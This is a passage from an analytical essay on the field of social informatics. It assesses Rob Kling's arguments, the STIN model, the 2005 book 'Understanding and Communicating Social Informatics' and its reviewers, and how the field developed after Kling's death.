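Molecular biologists also needed support to use the Worm Community System, a network that let them work together across hundreds of university laboratories. Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder found that the system was technically well designed but worked poorly in practice, because many laboratories lacked people who could maintain the connection and use the Unix operating system. Kling concluded that organizations bringing the Internet to disadvantaged groups, such as pupils at poor schools or the rural working class, should supply training and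 technical help along with computers.

Kling added a less convincing argument from national statistics. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in 1999 that the gap in Internet access between the highest and lowest income groups had grown by 29 percent in a year. Computers and connections were getting cheaper, so Kling reasoned that the cost of equipment could not explain the growing gap. But gaps usually widen while a new technology spreads. If use rises from 20 to 40 percent in a rich group and from 5 to 15 percent in a poor one, the gap grows from 15 points to 25 even though the poor group has tripled its use. Falling prices alone can produce this pattern if better-off households become able to afford the technology first.

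Another figure in the same report supports him better. Households with incomes of at least $75,000 were more than nine times as likely as the poorest to own a computer, but more than 20 times as likely to have Internet access. Something besides the lack of a computer was keeping poorer households offline. It could have been a lack of know-how, though it could also have been the monthly bill.

Kling expected good social access to "prove troublesome for many people". He was arguing against analysts who thought that falling costs and rising skills would solve most of the problem. Those analysts were closer to the truth about who would get online. The large majority of Americans did so over the next two decades, many with phones that need none of the configuration that defeated the HomeNet families. Kling's claim was about getting good use from the Internet, so the number of users does not refute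 it. But he gave no date and did not say how many people would count as "many", so it is hard to see what evidence could. His advice to pay for help as well as machines is easier to defend than the forecast, because it assumes only that some people cannot manage alone.

### Objections to STIN

Kling developed the model further in a 2003 article with Geoffrey McKim and A. King. Eric Meyer summarizes their procedure in *Socio-Technical Interaction Networks* (2006). A researcher identifies the people who interact with a system, sorts them into groups and asks what incentives each group has. The researcher then looks for people whom the system leaves out and for interactions that participants do not want, examines how everyone already communicates, and traces the flow of money. Finally, the researcher identifies where the designers could have chosen differently and relates those choices to the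 earlier findings.

Looking for excluded people is the most distinctive step, since a diagram of a network normally shows only the people in it. The procedure also separates STIN from actor-network theory, an approach associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which objects as well as people can act. Kling and his co-authors were much more cautious about saying that objects act, and they wanted their findings to influence design.

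Meyer studied under Kling and is sympathetic to the model but frank about its problems. Several colleagues had asked him whether everything that involves both people and technology is a STIN. If so, the label is uninformative. Meyer considered the question unresolved.

Kling chose the word "network" because its parts also belong to other networks, so a researcher has no obvious place to draw the boundary. ETAI's network includes its authors and its board, and presumably the universities that employ them, the agencies that fund the universities, and so on. The 2003 procedure sensibly begins by identifying a "relevant population", but the researcher still has to decide what is relevant. Two researchers could draw different boundaries around the same journal and give different reasons for its decline.

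Researchers have also mostly used the model after the fact. Kling described his analysis of the journals as "post hoc", and Kristin Eschenfelder and a colleague used the same term for their STIN study of Web systems at four large American manufacturers. Someone who already knows that a journal failed can always find a missing relationship to blame. Kling seems to have been aware of this, because he asked his readers to work out which journal was viable before he told them. That was a fair challenge, though anyone who had read the previous pages would know which answer he wanted. Researchers can carry out every step of the procedure before they know whether a system will succeed, and they have since tried to use STIN to anticipate unintended consequences. A convincing test would follow a set of new journals or websites, with predictions written down at the start.

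Meyer also considers whether STIN researchers need a straw man. Their studies usually begin with a "Standard Model", the simple view that everyone supposedly holds, and then argue against it. He defends the practice as part of the field's critical outlook and as good storytelling, and recalls that Kling liked to interrupt a debate with "Look, it is a simple story". This defense is weak because a well-told story can still misrepresent the other side. Kling wrote that even the strongest proponents of electronic journals agreed that technology alone could not ensure a journal's quality.

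The better reply is that some studies test claims people actually made. The founders of arXiv, an online archive where physicists and mathematicians post papers before publication, had said that it would make science more democratic. Meyer and Kling examined who posted papers there over time and found that it was not making science more equal, at least among authors. The data could have shown the opposite, so the study's claim could be refuted even if the model behind it cannot.

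Sawyer and Tyworth (2006), in *Social Informatics: Principles, Theory, and Practice*, applied STIN to a computer system that law enforcement agencies around San Diego use to share information. The system and the public agency that runs it had developed together over some 20 years, so neither could be understood without the other. Its managers still preferred small projects with quick results because a costly upgrade had failed a decade earlier. Patrol officers at one agency rarely used the system, while federal agents used it extensively because their own dispatchers were slow to respond.

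All of this fits the model. But the patrol officers stayed away partly because they had technical trouble getting access, and Sawyer and Tyworth concede that STIN does not easily represent what particular features of a technology allow people to do. They found the same weakness in Lamb and Kling's "social actor" model, which focuses on the choices of individuals with several roles and loyalties rather than on the shape of the network. This is an awkward gap in a model that is supposed to give technology and society equal weight, because a researcher trying to correct technological determinism could easily describe the people in detail but the technology only vaguely.

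By the end of 2005, ten published articles had cited the 2003 paper, and most of the researchers using STIN were Kling's former students and close colleagues. Meyer pointed out that Latour's *Science in Action*, which later gathered over 2,000 citations, had only 38 after its first two years. He thought STIN was too nebulous to attract newcomers. Researchers had variously called it a methodology, a framework and a kind of thing that exists in the world. Meyer proposed calling it a "strategy" instead, meaning a way to choose and look at problems. The name is accurate, but it claims much less than "theory" would, because a strategy can stop being useful but can't be proved false.

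## The 2005 book and the attempt to build a field

Kling's group left the 1997 workshop with a definition and a plan for a book. According to Corrall's review in Ariadne, they wanted to capture the workshop's ideas and enthusiasm and launch the field with its first monograph. Morrison (2010), in *Socio-technical Network Analysis*, notes that the book was still in progress when Kling died in 2003, which left Rosenbaum and Sawyer to finish it. *Understanding and Communicating Social Informatics* (Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer, 2005) appeared in September 2005, eight years after the workshop.

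By then the authors had a broader aim. In the preface they describe the book as "an overview, designed to be short, readable in pieces", for colleagues and anyone else who wants to study computing from a social perspective. They name four groups of readers, all of whom could pass the ideas on: people who plan courses on ICTs and social change, teachers and researchers in the field, policy analysts, and funders of research. They considered students and working professionals an important audience for the findings, but directed them to more accessible books and articles.

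Chapter 1 defines the field and discusses the gap between scholarly and popular writing about computers. Chapter 2 reviews what researchers had found about the consequences of ICTs. The next three chapters apply those findings to system design, public policy and teaching. Chapter 6 is about communicating the research to professionals and other academics, and chapter 7 summarizes the book and calls for more theory. According to the table of contents from the publisher, Information Today, chapters 4 to 6 take up 94 of the 154 pages of main text, while chapters 2 and 3, on the findings and the design principles, take up 38.

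### Seven key ideas

Chapter 5 has a list of the ideas that the authors wanted computing students to learn:

- The context in which people use an ICT directly affects its meaning and role.
- ICTs are not value neutral, because their use creates winners and losers.
- The use of ICTs has multiple and often paradoxical effects.
- The use of ICTs has ethical aspects.
- ICTs are configurable, so people can assemble similar components into different systems.
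- ICTs follow trajectories, in which a system's history affects what people do with it next.
- The design, development and use of a system evolve together.

In *Critical Professional Discourses About Information and Communications Technologies and Social Life*, Kling (2002) retells two cases that fit the first two ideas. In the first, underwriters at Lloyd's of London used a computerized trading system that changed little between 1990 and 1998, while the terms of the argument about it changed several times. People disputed whether it should place risks automatically or only record deals they had already made by talking to each other. In the second, the researcher Geoff Walsham found that some people in the organizations he studied thought Lotus Notes gave power to low-level staff. Others thought it gave power to senior managers, who could now watch what their subordinates in distant offices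 were doing and discussing. The same staff may be both winners and losers under such a system if they gain a voice but lose their privacy.

The law firm Suchman studied can illustrate the ethical idea, because the clerks' jobs depended on how the firm's managers chose to use the software.

The list is uneven. Hardly anyone would deny that using computers has ethical aspects, so a student learns little from that item without cases. The claim about winners and losers is stronger, though it is worded more cautiously in a chapter 2 heading, where there "can be" negative consequences for some stakeholders. The cautious wording is easier to defend, since a new system might leave everyone in an office better off, but the blunt wording may be better for teaching because a student who expects losers will look for them.

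Another heading in chapter 2, "ICTs Rarely Cause Social Transformations", is bolder than anything on the list. It is hard to reconcile with an essay that Sawyer later co-wrote with Meyer and others in the 2019 journal issue. They write that the nature of work has "changed fundamentally" and that the Internet and smaller computers made new kinds of work possible, such as mobile work and work through online platforms. The heading can still be true if "cause" means to cause unaided, but then it only repeats the rejection of technological determinism, and a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the changes themselves are rare.

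### Social design and policy advice

The design chapter contrasts "social design" with a designer-centered approach, in which engineers decide what a system should do and then deliver it. A table compares the two on 14 dimensions, and three of the differences have their own sections.

One difference is that social designers plan for many kinds of people, uses, settings and data. A designer who imagined a single typical user of the San Diego police system would have missed the difference between patrol officers and federal agents. Social designers also expect design to continue while people use the system, as in Kling's sociotechnical model. The last difference concerns agency. The people who design and install a system could have made different choices, so "the computer requires it" is a poor answer to a complaint.

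The book calls usability, the effort to make software easy to operate, only a partial response to the problem. In Kling's Notes case, for instance, easier software would not have fixed the incentives.

This also answers part of an objection from Mason (2006), in *Understanding and Communicating Social Informatics*, a review with the same title as the book. Mason thought the industry had already learned the basic lessons, citing the thousands of hours Microsoft spent on usability research. His other point, which is harder to answer, is about how software is made. In the mid-1990s, he writes, developers usually built a custom system for each organization, but by 2006 they were assembling modular programs. A company that sells one program to thousands of customers cannot study every workplace. Customers would then have to do most of the social design themselves, as their managers decide which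 functions to switch on and who may see what. The idea that ICTs are configurable allows for this, but the work would shift to people who may have no training in design.

The book's worked example for policy analysts is a proposal to replace textbooks with notebook computers. Sawyer and Rosenbaum had applied the same kind of reasoning in 2000 to the national effort to connect American schools to the Internet. Supporters believed that a connection would improve learning and prepare pupils for jobs. Sawyer and Rosenbaum pointed out that most teachers could not use networked computers in their lessons, and would need training and then continuing support. Most schools also kept their computers in special labs, away from ordinary classes. Even if schools fixed both problems, they argued, someone would still have to show how computing improves learning.

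An analyst who follows these steps will produce a more accurate budget than one who counts only cables and machines. To judge whether the whole program is worth its cost, a legislature would also need to compare pupils' results in schools that had the connection, the training and the support with results in schools that spent the money on something else.

### What computing students should learn

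In a 2002 paper, Kling explained why he put so much effort into teaching. He suspected that many of the disappointing computer projects of the 1990s would have gone better if the professionals involved had understood organizations. He offered as a model John Roebling, who studied the failures of earlier suspension bridges before designing the Brooklyn Bridge. Kling also used Roebling, who loved bridges, to explain that "critical" work is more than finding fault. Computing students have a harder time learning from failure because companies can keep failed systems private, whereas bridges collapse in public.

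American universities were awarding about 35,000 bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science a year. Kling believed that only a small fraction of these students encountered any serious research on computers and social life, because few departments required a course on it. He blamed a "critical chill". In the 1960s, academics in other fields had looked down on computer science as mere programming, and computer scientists raised their standing by treating mathematics as the only real theory. Ideas such as the sociotechnical network therefore seemed to lack rigor, and departments chose students, judged research and planned courses accordingly.

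Kling admitted that this explanation was speculative. Part of his evidence was a Google search from May 2002 that found about 900 pages with the phrase "logical foundations of computer science" and none with "social foundations of computer science". That shows only that nobody used the second phrase. He also reported that computer science departments were producing less critical research than in the late 1970s, which would be better evidence, but he gave no count. He placed his hopes in the new information schools, though he was not a neutral judge of them because he taught at one. Many of these schools had grown out of library schools and already employed social scientists.

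*Social Informatics Education in I-Schools* (Robbin, Hara and Day, 2005) reports that Kling wanted students to take the critical approach to any system they worked on and form their own view of it. He recommended case studies, local community projects and internships, and wanted teachers to work the subject into the whole curriculum. Robbin and colleagues also tried to find out how far information and library schools had done this, but it "proved to be nearly impossible", so even sympathetic colleagues at Indiana could not tell whether the program was succeeding.

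The program also had a moral purpose. Robbin and Day argue in *On Rob Kling* that Kling meant social informatics to intervene in how people understood, valued and even designed technology. In 1973 Kling wrote about how computers could help create "a mature and humane society". A year later he proposed "person-centered standards", by which a good system gives people a sense of competence and authority.

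These standards can conflict with an employer's wishes. Kling wrote that analysts who raise critical questions sometimes come into conflict with powerful interests. The conflict was mild in the law firm Suchman studied, because the clerks' judgment was useful to the firm. A harder case would be a system that worked well and saved money but made its operators miserable. "Person-centered standards" would count against it, but they do not specify how much money a firm should give up, or what a junior programmer should do when the firm refuses. Robbin and Day themselves consider the critical part of Kling's work undeveloped.

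### Reaching the professionals

Better courses would not help the roughly two million computing professionals already working in the United States. Kling's 2002 paper explains that research rarely reached them because they read trade newspapers and the business magazines found on airplanes, while researchers published in scholarly journals held in university libraries. In chapter 6 of the book, the authors ask researchers to "shoulder the responsibility" for closing this gap.

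They suggested that researchers learn more about professionals, choose topics with them in mind, and meet them at regular forums. They also proposed continuing education and "ICT extension services", a name that recalls the advisers American universities send to farmers. They expected competition from consulting firms, which already sold advice to the same professionals.

Kling's own argument about incentives suggests a problem with this plan. Universities mostly promote researchers for scholarly publications, so a young professor has little incentive to spend a year running workshops for programmers, much as the associates had little incentive to learn Notes without paid time to do it. Yet none of the book's seven strategies for reaching professionals is to change how universities reward their staff.

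### How reviewers judged the book

Corrall called the book "clearly a landmark text" and recommended it as the place to start. Corrall found chapters 2 and 3 informative and concise, but thought chapters 4 to 6 were longer than necessary and "in serious danger of over-stating their case". Wilson was more critical. He judged the agenda "political", because its aim was to establish social informatics as a discipline, and he thought the book was an insider's text that gave little guidance on the field's subject or methods.

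The book's stated purpose answers part of Corrall's criticism. It was written for course planners and research funders, who should expect chapters on teaching and outreach. Corrall also overstates the length of the teaching chapter, which is 22 pages according to the table of contents, not 40. But the complaint about chapter 4 is fair, because about 18 of its 32 pages are a history of policy bodies such as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which is a lot for an overview meant to be short.

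The 2005 book overstates its case most clearly at the end, where it calls for social informatics to become "the core knowledge base for understanding computing". Understanding computing requires knowing how computers work, and social informatics has no theory of that. It also borrows much of its social theory from other fields.

Wilson's complaint about methods is the more serious one, even though the authors could reply that a topic defines the field, so it has no method of its own to teach. They named researchers among their readers, and a newcomer has to choose between interviews, a survey and a year of observation. A chapter of good and bad examples would have helped with that choice more than the history of policy bodies.

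More fundamentally, Mason wrote that social informatics had "never really taken off as an academic discipline", and he did not see why computing needed a special body of knowledge about its human side when physics and biology did not. Medicine is a good counterexample, since it has long had its own ethics and sociology. His belief that designers and users had learned their lessons also looks too hopeful. An article by McCoy and Rosenbaum in the 2019 journal issue describes universities that built "dashboards" of data to support decisions, but the users' own practices made the dashboards useless for that purpose. Rosenbaum had a stake in the argument, but this is just the kind of failure the book describes.

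### The field after Kling

Sanfilippo and Fichman divide the research into four periods: foundational work before 1990, expansion in the 1990s, coherence from 2000 to 2005 and diversification from 2006. By their account, the field was most unified while Kling set its agenda and began to fragment without him. Their choice of material probably exaggerates this pattern, because a history that follows one man's work will tend to make the field look unified while he is publishing. They illustrate the years before 1990 with four papers by Kling and Iacono, and they extend the period of coherence two years past Kling's death because his publications were still appearing.

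Disagreement had begun before Kling died. Sanfilippo and Fichman cite a 2002 article by Philip Agre as a sign that researchers were starting to question early findings, including the claim that ICTs favor the status quo. The dispute mattered because that claim generalizes "reinforcement politics", the best theory to come out of the local government study. Sanfilippo and Fichman consider this questioning healthy and self-critical. Yet they list the same claim among their findings for the years after 2006, without explaining what evidence restored it.

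Fichman and Rosenbaum describe a social informatics symposium held every fall since 2005, with prizes for the best papers. Their 2014 collection grew out of the 2012 meeting. Morrison reported in 2010 that more than a dozen universities in Britain and the rest of Europe had active research centers, but also repeated the charge of a "failure to launch", since few people beyond Kling's former students and colleagues had adopted the approach. One suggested cause was the name, because "informatics" by then usually meant managing large sets of data, as in bioinformatics. Another was that people who did this research in other disciplines often called it something else.

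That second cause makes the decline hard to measure. In his chapter of the 2014 collection, Rosenbaum treats social informatics as a scientific movement and, following the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, argues that such movements disappear through success as well as failure. If computer scientists and sociologists now routinely study technology in context, the label may have faded because the idea was widely accepted. Sanfilippo and Fichman found some support for this, since many researchers had moved to the label "sociotechnical" while working on the same problems. The change of label does not show that Kling's group persuaded them, because others had been studying technology and society for just as long. In the same collection, Meyer worried that social informatics was more visible in course lists and unpublished papers than in refereed journals, and might become irrelevant.

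Some researchers continued to use the framework by name. In 2007 Alexander Serenko and two colleagues applied it to intelligent agents, programs that act for people on the Web. They warned that such agents could rearrange work, erode trust in technology, reduce privacy and leave people socially detached. The warnings gave no dates or amounts, so it is easier to find later examples that fit them than to test them.

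By January 2019, when Meyer and colleagues introduced the journal issue, the subjects included "digital nomads" who work while traveling and archaeologists at a dig in Turkey. They contrast this range with Kling's time, when the setting was "always the workplace". The contrast is unfair to Kling, whose 1999 essay discussed families struggling to get online at home. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the field "matters now more than ever", but eight articles in a special issue are modest evidence for that claim.

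ASIS&T, the professional association behind the symposium, still presents social informatics as a field that newcomers can join. Its undated page, *About Social Informatics*, links to the Indiana center, now named after Kling, and to a reading list whose newest item is the 2014 collection. The page does not show how many people still teach or publish under the name "social informatics", and the 2019 essay is too old to establish the state of the field in 2026.
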